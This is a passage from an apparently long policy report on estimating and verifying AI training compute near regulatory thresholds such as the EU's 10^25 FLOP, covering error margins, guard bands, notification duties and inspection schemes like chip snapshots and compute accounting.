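Larger comparisons show closer agreement. Epoch AI's 2022 guide tried both methods on a few models, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues present a later comparison of 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The methods differed by a factor of 1.4 (±0.68). Erben and colleagues call the estimates comparable, which is fair for deciding whether a model's compute is nearer 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. But a factor of 1.4 would raise the invented developer's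 estimate from 9 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Errors with complete records

A developer with full logs knows the number of parameters, the tokens processed and the hours each chip ran. It can remove the 6% error for long texts by using the detailed formula. According to Erben and colleagues, element-wise and normalisation operations, which are the small adjustments between the big multiplications, are a negligible part of the total.

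Hardware failures also make little difference. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware reportedly fails about every 30 minutes. After a failure, the software may have to return to its last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since then. But during Llama 3's training, failures every three hours lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

For a developer with good records, the main risk is using the wrong definition. Confusing HFU with MFU can add a third to the estimate, and using the wrong peak speed or the monitor's version of utilisation can double it. Estimates are also harder to make when several programs share a chip, because current tools can't measure each program's share of the chip's utilisation. Profilers, which count a model's operations as it runs, haven't always been a reliable alternative. Epoch AI found in 2022 that the ones it tried often gave wrong results when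 they had to include the backward pass.

If the developer avoids these mistakes, an error of a few percent seems achievable for an ordinary dense model, though no published comparison tests this directly. Erben and colleagues stress that neither method gives the exact number of operations, which can change slightly with driver settings, the chip's instructions and the software that translates the training program for the chip. They suggest that regulators allow a margin of error, and the Commission allows 30%.

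### Errors before training starts

Before training, the developer knows how many parameters the model will have and how many tokens it plans to use, so the formula's estimate is as accurate as the plan. In the worked example, training on a little under 1.7 trillion extra tokens, 12.5% more than planned, would add 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to the EU threshold. A developer might well add those tokens if the model were still improving when the planned data ran out.

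An error in the forecast utilisation makes the compute forecast wrong only if the developer fixes the training time and lets the amount of data vary. Suppose it books a cluster for a set period and expects a utilisation of 40%, which would give a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the engineers reach 45% throughout and train until the booking ends, the total will be 1.01 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If they stop after the planned number of tokens instead, they will finish early and the total won't change. The hardware forecast therefore has to include a rule for when training stops as well as an estimate of utilisation.

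Guessing utilisation from published ranges would be risky. If a developer assumes 40% and the true value is within Epoch AI's range of 30–50%, the total could be up to 25% lower or higher than forecast. With the range of 20–60%, the error could be up to 50% either way. A developer who has trained similar models can forecast much more accurately from its own past results. An older average may not help because utilisation may be rising over time, although Epoch AI found only weak evidence of this and described the data as poor.

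Post-training is probably the hardest part to forecast, because developers decide how long to continue as they see the results. The shares mentioned earlier ranged from 1% of pre-training compute for typical fine-tuning to about 20% of total compute for DeepSeek-R1. If a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and had no synthetic data to count, typical fine-tuning would bring the total to about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and a share like DeepSeek-R1's would bring it to about 10^25. Reinforcement learning makes forecasting harder because the developer has to predict both how many answers the model will generate and how many it will be trained on.

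### Estimates from outside

Outsiders usually lack at least one of the numbers in each formula. Epoch AI fills the gaps with assumptions and grades its confidence in the result. Each grade corresponds to a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Epoch AI's grade | 90% interval | Range if the estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25 |
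| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 9 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 2.9 × 10^23 to 2.8 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI classes its compute estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 as speculative because it inferred the hardware and training time from second-hand reports. An estimate of that quality near 10^25 FLOP is too imprecise to establish whether a model exceeds the European threshold, or even to rule out that it exceeds the higher American one.

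The factor of three attached to the confident grade is best read as the outer limit of a broad category, not as a measured error. The grade also covers totals that developers reported directly, where Epoch AI sees little room for error. A single grade covers compute, model size and the amount of training data, and is set by whichever of the three is least certain.

The size of the error depends on which fact is missing. If only the utilisation is missing, Epoch AI still considers the estimate confident. If the number format is unknown, the error can be larger. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one V100, an older Nvidia chip, but its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for multiplication. Epoch AI says these omissions could change the total by a factor of four. For iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's Image GPT, Epoch AI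 started from a known training time of about 2,500 V100-days, assumed a 16-bit format and 30% utilisation, and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

When even the training hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses these curves to estimate the compute of the model in question from its scores, checks how well this works with some of the scores left out, and factors in whatever it knows about the developer's hardware. For leading models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

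Estimating compute from capability can give an outsider some idea of how much compute a secretive developer used, but it is weak evidence that a model crossed a legal threshold. A model that learned from a much stronger one could score highly with little training compute. The method is also circular for regulators, who use compute to predict capability, because it infers compute from capability in the first place. Epoch AI itself excludes such estimates from studies of how compute and capability are related.

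An outsider with access to the machines can estimate compute more accurately. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes an experiment in which an estimator used hardware readings, mainly power use, without seeing the program. On ordinary training workloads not used to calibrate it, the median error was 10.4%. But half the errors were larger than that, and the test used small artificial workloads on just two V100s. Estimating what utilisation a given workload should reach on a large cluster is still an open research problem, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

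### Choosing between the methods

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design whenever it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues find the two methods similarly accurate when all the information is available, and in their main text they recommend the hardware method for regulation. Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla helped write both Epoch AI's 2022 guide and the study by Erben and colleagues, so the two recommendations probably differ because they serve different purposes. Epoch AI wants the best estimate it can make from public facts, while a regulator also has to consider what companies are willing to disclose, and chip-hours and utilisation are less sensitive than a model's design and dataset size.

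The hardware method also doesn't need a new formula for each training technique. If a model plays games against itself or writes thousands of practice answers, the chips' records include that work. But they also include work that the law excludes, and only the design method can assign operations to particular techniques. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude specific techniques. The Commission's guidelines contain several such exclusions, which make the hardware method less suitable for the EU than it would be without them.

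In their annex, Erben and colleagues recommend using both methods and taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is twice their product divided by their sum. They say this makes the measurement more robust, but the harmonic mean is always closer to the smaller estimate, so it can favour a developer near a threshold. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.28 × 10^25, the ordinary average is 1.04 × 10^25, while the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold of 10^25.

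Averaging makes sense if both estimates have random errors of about the same size, but many of the errors above aren't random. If a developer correctly calculates 9 × 10^24 FLOP from the design and gets 1.2 × 10^25 from the chips because it used HFU, the harmonic mean is about 1.03 × 10^25, which wrongly puts the model above the threshold. It would be better to find out why the results differ. Elsewhere in the study, Erben and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which developers usually start with the simple formula and do a more detailed calculation if the hardware estimate is far from it.

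## What an error margin means close to the threshold

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". The developer in the worked example estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP. By that standard, the true total could be from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU threshold of 10^25 lies inside this range, so the estimate alone doesn't show whether the model is above or below it.

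The same goes for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 divided by 1.3) and 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 divided by 0.7). The Commission calculates the 30% margin from the estimate, not the true total, so a developer can overestimate by up to 43% of the true total but underestimate by only 23%. A developer who counts recomputation by mistake, which adds up to a third, would therefore stay within the margin, but one who leaves out a quarter of the compute would not.

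The Commission expects a notification when "the estimated value" meets the threshold, regardless of the error margin. A developer with an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 therefore has to notify even though the true total might be 8.4 × 10^24. The wording also leaves developers some room to choose an estimate below the threshold. If a developer's engineers think 1.2 × 10^25 is the likeliest total, an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 is still within 30% of it. The Commission presumably wants the developer's best estimate, but it only asks for one that is accurate enough. However, it requires developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and an inspector who read those records could find the better figure.

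### False alarms, misses and guard bands

An authority that checks a developer's total makes measurement errors of its own. It raises a false alarm if it measures a model as over the threshold when the true total is under it, and the opposite mistake is called a miss.

Suppose the authority's measurements have a 30% error margin, meaning that about two thirds of them fall between the true total divided by 1.3 and the true total multiplied by 1.3. If the authority acts whenever a measurement exceeds 10^25, it has a 34% chance of wrongly acting on a model with a true total of 9 × 10^24 and a 36% chance of missing a model with a true total of 1.1 × 10^25.

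An authority that worries more about misses can act at a lower measured level. The gap between that level and the legal threshold is a guard band. The errors here are multiplicative, so it is easiest to work with logarithms. Assume that the logarithm of the measurement equals the logarithm of the true total plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a model exactly at the threshold T, 5% of measurements then fall more than 1.645σ below the logarithm of T. Setting the action level A at that point gives

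A = T × exp(−z × σ)

where z is 1.645 if the authority accepts a 5% chance of a miss, and 2.326 if it accepts 1%. Models further above the threshold are less likely to slip through. For a typical error of 30%, σ is the natural logarithm of 1.3, or 0.26. For a factor of two, it is 0.69.

A guard band reduces the compute that lawful developers can safely use by more than the gap between T and A. Even a developer with perfect records doesn't know which way the authority's measurement will err. To have a 95% chance of being measured below A, the developer needs a second margin of the same size, which lowers its maximum true total to T × exp(−2 × z × σ).

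| Typical error | Action level, 5% chance of a miss | Action level, 1% chance of a miss | Most a developer can use with a 95% chance of no action (at the 5% level) | Lawful compute given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.2 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 15% |
| 30% | 6.5 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 58% |
| Factor of two | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 90% |

With errors of a factor of two, a threshold of 10^25 is effectively 10^24 for a cautious developer. With errors of 30%, the developer in the worked example has an 89% chance of measuring above the action level, even though its run is 10% below the legal threshold. With errors of about 5%, the guard band is much smaller, and the developer would need to cut its run by only about 6% to be reasonably safe.

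These numbers depend on what "30%" means, which the Commission doesn't specify. If nine in ten estimates fall within that margin, then σ is 0.16 and the action level for a 5% chance of a miss rises to 7.7 × 10^24. The formula also assumes that errors are random and centred on the true total, so a guard band gives little protection if a developer leaves out a whole stage of training.

### How many models are close to the threshold

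Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. In mid-2025 the list had 33 models, 25 of them with a numerical estimate, and six of those estimates were between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. Epoch AI believed another 22 models were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule them out. The true count could therefore have been from about 30 to 55.

One of the six is Inflection AI's Inflection-2.5. The company reported using 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 10^25 FLOP for the model's weaker predecessor, so Epoch AI assumed Inflection-2.5 took at least as much and put it on the list.

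Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some models from benchmark scores alone. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In two of the tests, the estimate was above the EU threshold when the actual compute was below it. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24.

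Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They first project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year, an average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3 that gives the forecast three times as much weight. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. The largest model each year gets between 5% and 50% of the training compute. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, and draw random models of each size until the compute runs out. They repeat the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

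| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The table gives the median, with the 90% interval in brackets. Kumar and Manning checked their model by running it on 2020–2023, and all the real counts fell within its intervals. This supports the model less than they suggest, because they set its parameters using data from the same years. Epoch AI's count is also a weak test of the forecast, since both 33 and 55 fall within the interval for the end of 2025.

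Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest computing cluster instead, and forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. That is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use the same database of notable models, so gaps in it could affect both. Erben and colleagues are far less certain, with projections for 10^25 that range from 25 to 2,007 models across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

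None of these forecasts gives the number of models the EU will regulate. Some models are never sold there, for example, and companies that substantially modify someone else's model may have duties of their own. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually provide an official count. The list won't include models just below the threshold unless the Commission designates them.

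Kumar and Manning's results allow a rough estimate of how many models will be close to the threshold. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 6–8 new models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest model, 14–16 within one order, and 20–24 within one and a half. Models are therefore spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, at about 15 for each factor of ten. The range from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 covers 27% of a factor of ten, so it would contain about four new models a year. Errors of a factor of two widen the range to 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, which would contain about nine. Both estimates are probably too low, because the database omits many models that are much smaller than the largest ones.

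If that is right, the number of doubtful cases each year stays roughly constant while the number of models clearly above 10^25 keeps growing, so a regulator would be unsure about a shrinking share of the models it oversees. But the estimate assumes that developers ignore the threshold when they decide how much compute to use.

### Stopping just below the threshold

Economists call it bunching when firms cluster just below the level at which a rule starts to apply. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, which is a reason to expect little bunching here. This is convincing for large cuts, such as the 80% cut that would bring a planned 5 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU threshold, but less so for small ones. A developer that wanted to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut only 9%. The compute used for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so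 this cut sets a developer back by less than a month of growth. Avoiding years of evaluations, incident reports and security requirements could easily be worth that delay.

There is no good evidence yet on whether developers deliberately stop just below the threshold. The six models that Epoch AI places at 1.0–1.2 × 10^25 are above the threshold, whereas bunching would put them just below it, and they date from before the EU's duties applied. Bunching would also be hard to see from outside. If ten developers all stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 and an outsider's estimates were typically off by a factor of two, most of the estimates would fall between about 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, and the cluster would look like an ordinary spread of models.

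Reported figures could bunch just below the threshold even if the real ones didn't. For Phi-3 Mini, the two estimation methods differed by a factor of two, mostly because one relied on a guess at utilisation. A developer that can choose its method has an incentive to pick the one with the lower result. The AI Office can look for this because most providers of general-purpose models have to record their training compute in technical documentation, which the Office can request even from developers below the threshold. The main exception is that providers of some open-source models below the threshold don't have to keep this documentation. If several developers reported totals between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25, the Office would have good reason to ask how they calculated them.

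### When a developer has to notify

Because the two-week deadline for notification can start before a model meets the threshold, the Commission expects developers to estimate the model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to monitor the model's actual and expected compute throughout training and the rest of its life. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it. Rounding adds an error of at most 5%, compared with the 30% margin.

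In the worked example, it isn't obvious when the developer's duty to notify begins. The Commission wants notice before training is complete if the developer can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. If the forecast is 9 × 10^24 with a typical error of 30%, the total has about a one in three chance of exceeding 10^25. The Commission doesn't give a probability, so the developer can't tell whether one in three counts as reasonably likely. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators provide clear standards for this.

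They also compare six points when a developer might have to notify the regulator. Notice during infrastructure planning, 3–12 months before training, would give the regulator the most time to prepare, but the developer then has only a rough idea of the model's size. After training, which usually takes 2–6 months, the total is known, but it is too late for any precautions during the run. They recommend notifying when the developer commits resources to pre-training. By then it has finished its small-scale experiments, fixed the design and reserved the chips, but hasn't yet used most of the compute. The main text puts this between a few days and two weeks before training starts, although the summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. The summary also suggests a fuller notice after training and another when the model is final.

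A forecast works well for a developer planning to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, since no plausible error would bring it below the threshold. It is less useful near 10^25, where crossing the threshold may depend on a decision about post-training made several months later, so the duty to monitor matters more than the first estimate. The two-week deadline for notice also allows some overshoot. A cluster that performs 8 × 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks adds 1.6 × 10^24 in two, so a run that crossed 10^25 unexpectedly could reach 1.16 × 10^25 before the notice was due.

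Continuous training, in which a developer keeps updating the same model indefinitely, has no obvious starting date. Erben and colleagues would require such a developer to give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

### Errors at a filter

Heim and Koessler aren't very concerned about measurement errors. They note that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but say the exact details are "not critical" because compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth, and a factor of two equals six months. A filter that catches a new generation of models two months early or late is still mostly effective. Erben and colleagues also accept that classification by compute doesn't have to be perfect, since the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses.

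The EU also makes the threshold less rigid by letting developers contest a classification. When a developer argues that its model isn't among the most advanced, the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25. It also expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. A model at 1.05 × 10^25 therefore has a better chance of an exemption than one at 10^26, and its chances should improve as other models get stronger.

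A threshold used as a filter can tolerate errors of 30% if crossing it leads only to closer scrutiny. But the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is about twice what Heim and Koessler estimated 10^25 FLOP would cost.

Suppose the developer in the worked example estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith and doesn't notify, and the AI Office later establishes that the true total was 1.1 × 10^25. The true total is 22% higher than the estimate, which is within the 30% that the accuracy standard allows. That should be a good defence against a charge of careless estimation. But the Act's threshold has no margin, and the extra duties apply from the moment the model meets it. The Commission can designate a model whose provider failed to notify, and may fine the provider. Its guidelines don't promise to spare providers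 whose estimates were within 30%, and such a promise wouldn't bind the Court of Justice.

The AI Office could deal with this by using separate action levels for questions and for fines. Asking a developer to explain its figures takes little effort, so the Office could do that at 6.5 × 10^24 if its own measurements typically err by 30%. For fines, it would put the guard band above the threshold, with a plus sign in the formula, to protect developers who are really below it. With the same 30% error, a level of 1.54 × 10^25 gives a 5% chance of wrongly fining a developer exactly at the threshold. If errors are typically a factor of two, that level rises to 3.1 × 10^25. Between the levels for questions and fines, the Office would need better records to justify a penalty. A developer who is unsure can also approach the Office first, since the Commission encourages informal contact during training.

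### Errors at a cap

Heim and Koessler's argument from growth applies to a filter, where developers soon move past the range in which a 30% error matters, but not to a cap. A cap keeps developers from moving past that range, and those who would have gone further have a reason to train as close to the cap as possible. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If developers obeyed the cap, many of those models could end up within 30% of it, compared with about four by chance. These models would be the hardest for the authority to classify, and its decisions about them would have the largest consequences.

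A guard band below a cap also keeps developers from using some of the compute that the treaty permits. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors' measurements were typically off by 30%, inspectors would act on any measurement above 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a cautious developer would stop at about 4.2 × 10^23. If measurements were typically off by a factor of two, the developer would stop at about 10^23, a tenth of the permitted amount.

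The drafters can avoid much of this by building the margin into the cap itself. Suppose a run becomes dangerous only at ten times the cap. Even if measurements typically err by a factor of two, the chance that such a run measures below the cap is about 1 in 2,000, so inspectors could act at the cap with no further guard band. A run slightly above the cap might escape detection, but it would be far from the dangerous level. But nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and it probably falls as algorithms improve. The calculation also covers only honest errors, and a developer trying to hide a run could understate its compute by much more.

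Lawful developers would still face false alarms. With no guard band and a typical error of 30%, a developer 10% below the cap would have a 34% chance of a reading above it, as in the EU example. If a treaty counted every such reading as a breach, it would accuse many innocent developers. If it used these readings as grounds for inspection instead, it would need a way to resolve doubtful cases, such as access to the developer's logs, where errors of a few percent seem achievable. Forecasting errors matter less, because a developer can stop a run as its total compute approaches the cap. But because training can't be undone, the authority would need to be able to check that total before the run crossed the cap.

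## How an outsider can confirm a declared total

The developer in the worked example declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP. To confirm that figure, the AI Office has to establish that the training took place as described and that the developer didn't leave out any other training. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems, because even a perfect record of one run doesn't show whether other chips were used for more training.

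Attestation is evidence that lets an outsider confirm a declared total without relying on the developer's word. The methods that are ready to use mostly don't provide this because they start from the developer's own records. The methods that need the least trust in the developer depend on hardware or tests that engineers haven't finished.

### Documents and staff

The simplest check is to repeat the developer's calculation using the parameter and token counts in its documentation. This catches arithmetic mistakes and wrong definitions, but if the developer understated the token count, the false total will pass.

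Erben and colleagues also suggest checking that the estimate from the model's design agrees with the estimate from the chips. To hide part of the run, the developer would then have to falsify its training logs and its chip records consistently. The check adds nothing if the developer worked out the utilisation from the number of tokens. It can expose a total that is several times too low, but it can't distinguish 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25, because honest estimates typically differ by a factor of about 1.4.

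Inspectors could also interview employees. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people, and an engineer who worked on the run might notice that the declaration leaves out half the training data. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet relevant employees in a building the inspectors control, and ask them to check the parts of the declaration they know about. Every visit would last equally long, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Interviews can reveal a false FLOP figure, though they don't produce a figure themselves, and they need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect them to work well. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a developer might keep the number of people who know about a violation small and choose them for their loyalty.

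### Cloud providers' records

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own record of how many chips the developer used and for how long, because providers bill by the chip-hour. The developer can't alter these records.

Chip-hours give a firm upper limit on compute. At top speed, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million H100-hours in 16-bit training, or about 1.4 million with 8-bit numbers. A customer billed for one million H100-hours therefore can't have crossed the threshold on those chips in either format.

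For the developer in the example, the limit is too high to help. Its pre-training took 5.6 million H100-hours (3,350 chips for ten weeks), which at full speed would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming a typical utilisation of 30–50% lowers this to between 6 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, not counting post-training. For a closer estimate, the AI Office would need the actual utilisation, which would probably come from the developer. Provider records are therefore more useful for clearing small users than for settling cases near the threshold.

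A cloud provider may also be able to see which machines exchange data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre to serve customers and 20% for training, when the whole facility is training one model. A provider could detect this from the connections between machines, but a developer that owns its data centre has no independent provider to check its claim. Petrie and Aarne think providers are suitable intermediaries for domestic regulation, but doubt that rival states would agree on a company to trust with so much information.

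### Snapshots of the model

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that doesn't require trusting the developer or a cloud provider. Inspectors would collect traces of training from the chips themselves and make the developer account for them.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments and copies those weights to the developer's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that identifies the weights because nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same hash. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can change, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because a developer who could predict it could load false weights just before each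 copy is made.

Inspectors then choose chips at random from a register of all the chips the developer owns. They visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site, where they check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

For every hash the inspectors find, the developer has to provide a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the full model saved along the way). Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors rerun only parts of it. They load one checkpoint, train it on the data listed in the transcript, and check whether the result approximately matches the next checkpoint. An exact match is unlikely because small hardware variations make even identical runs diverge.

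The re-execution runs on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and the inspectors learn only whether the transcript passed. If it did, software on the same cluster can calculate the FLOP total from the model's size and the amount of data. The remaining error comes from the design method and is perhaps a few percent for an ordinary dense model.

Inspectors can find a large run by checking relatively few chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly performs 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP on some of them over a year. This would take at least 314 chips. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips used will log at least one in a 30-day inspection period. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of containing evidence. If inspectors check 771 randomly chosen chips over the year, the chance that they find no evidence is 10%.

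| Compute to detect (FLOP) | H100s needed for one year | Inspections a year, out of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, out of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 19 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The table gives Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of detection, assuming the chips run at full speed. Larger runs are easier to find because they use more chips. Shavit also estimated that monitoring 10 million faster chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

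However, the 90% applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from before the run reached the threshold doesn't show a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP uses 10^25 FLOP after passing the EU threshold, while a run of 1.1 × 10^25 uses only a tenth as much after that point. With the same number of inspections, the chance of finding a snapshot that shows a violation falls from 90% to about 20%.

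Shavit argues that missing such small violations may not matter much, since extra compute improves models slowly. Inspectors could also plan their inspections around half the legal threshold. This would take about twice as many inspections but give them a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the second half of any run that reaches 10^25 FLOP, so they would know which run to examine.

### Spreading a run over more chips

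Shavit proves that a developer can't lower the chance of detection by spreading a training run over many chips and using each one for a short time. Most chips log a snapshot only every ten days or so, so many of them might log nothing, but the run takes the same total chip-time and the expected number of snapshots stays the same. When the run uses few chips, several snapshots often end up on one chip, though one is enough to incriminate it. Using more chips spreads the snapshots out, so inspectors are more likely to pick a chip that has one.

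A run of H FLOP that lasts t days uses H/(at) chips, where a is the number of FLOP each chip performs in a day. If a chip logs f snapshots a day on average, its chance of logging at least one is 1 − e^(−ft). When the developer owns C chips in total, the probability that a randomly chosen chip contains evidence is

q = H/(aCt) × (1 − e^(−ft))

which rises as t gets shorter. (Shavit's published proof has an error in a derivative, but the result is correct, because (1 − e^(−x))/x falls as x increases.) Performing 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days takes about 3,800 H100s, and about 3,600 of them log a snapshot. Doing it in three days takes 38,000, and although only 26% of these log a snapshot, that is still 9,900 chips.

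A developer can slightly lower the chance of detection by using fewer chips for longer. Each round of inspections is then less likely to include one of those chips, but there are more rounds before the run is finished. Shavit calculates that the chance of detection falls by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long.

The theorem assumes that every chip logs snapshots at random times and at the same average rate. It also assumes that inspectors sample at random from all the developer's chips after the run has finished, that the firmware works, and that inspectors can recognise a snapshot from the forbidden run. The result therefore doesn't cover chips missing from the register or a developer that passes off parts of one run as separate models. If several companies each contribute a few chips, inspectors have to treat all their chips as one pool, which takes many more inspections.

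### How reliable the proofs are

The scheme fails if a developer can invent a transcript that fits the snapshot. Shavit based the re-execution test on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for showing who had trained a model. By 2023, other researchers had found ways to make false transcripts that passed the original proof-of-learning test.

Shavit's scheme needs a stronger test than proof-of-learning, which is meant to stop someone who has a copy of the model but doesn't know how its owner trained it. A developer hiding a run has the true transcript to work from, and might be willing to use more compute to forge a transcript than to train the model. Shavit left the design of a secure test as an open problem.

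Baker and colleagues describe some progress since then. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed checking that the starting weights and the order of the training data were random, which defeats forgeries that depend on a carefully arranged sequence of data. They also proposed checking whether each checkpoint had memorised the data it had just trained on, as a genuine one should. Their experiments supported these checks, but Baker and colleagues call the testing so far limited. Developers also cannot fix the order of the data in advance when a model generates it during training, as in much reinforcement learning. Inspectors would need to examine the code as well, because a developer could tamper with the training program instead of the data.

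Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination of checks would rule out every forgery. But a forger would have to pass all the checks at once, and Shavit points out that the forger would have to submit the transcript without knowing which checks inspectors will use. Inspectors could also keep the evidence and retest it when better methods exist. For now, re-execution seems more useful as a deterrent than as proof.

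Verification also faces practical obstacles. Re-execution requires access to the developer's code and weights, which under a treaty between rival states may be among the most sensitive information a government has. Scher and Thiergart describe building computing facilities that both sides trust as "a tall order". Many existing chips also lack the security features that Shavit's logging requires. Because the same chips do other work, such as climate modelling, Shavit would exempt some of them until inspectors can reliably recognise large training runs, so the guarantee would cover only the remaining chips.

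### Compute accounting

Inspectors can look for undeclared training by comparing the work they have verified with all the computing a facility could have done. If the two are nearly equal, the facility had too little computing left for another large run. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. It needs a way to verify the declared work, such as re-execution, and it covers only facilities inspectors know about.

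Suppose a data centre can perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, which takes about 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and inspectors verify jobs that add up to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 90% of the total. The other 10^25 FLOP is enough for a hidden training run at the EU threshold. The chips may have been idle or under repair, but the operator would need other evidence to show this, such as electricity readings.

To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the facility's capacity. To rule out a run at Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 99%. The larger the facility, the more complete the accounts have to be. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would use only 0.8% of its annual capacity. Checking the accounts monthly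 doesn't solve this, because a hidden run can continue from one month to the next.

The example also assumes that inspectors know how much computing the facility did, but no simple measurement shows this. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They describe three ways to deal with the problem.

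In the first, inspectors compare the hours that chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken. They can measure the active hours with electricity meters and cameras, but they have to assume a utilisation to calculate the expected hours. Suppose the operator of the 8,000 H100s honestly declares 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If inspectors assume 50% because they believe efficient operators reach it, the declared work explains only 80% of the active hours, and the operator seems to have hidden a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If they assume 40% but the operator can reach 50%, it can finish the declared work early and hide a run of that size. An error of ten percentage points in utilisation can therefore falsely suggest, or conceal, a run two and a half times the EU threshold.

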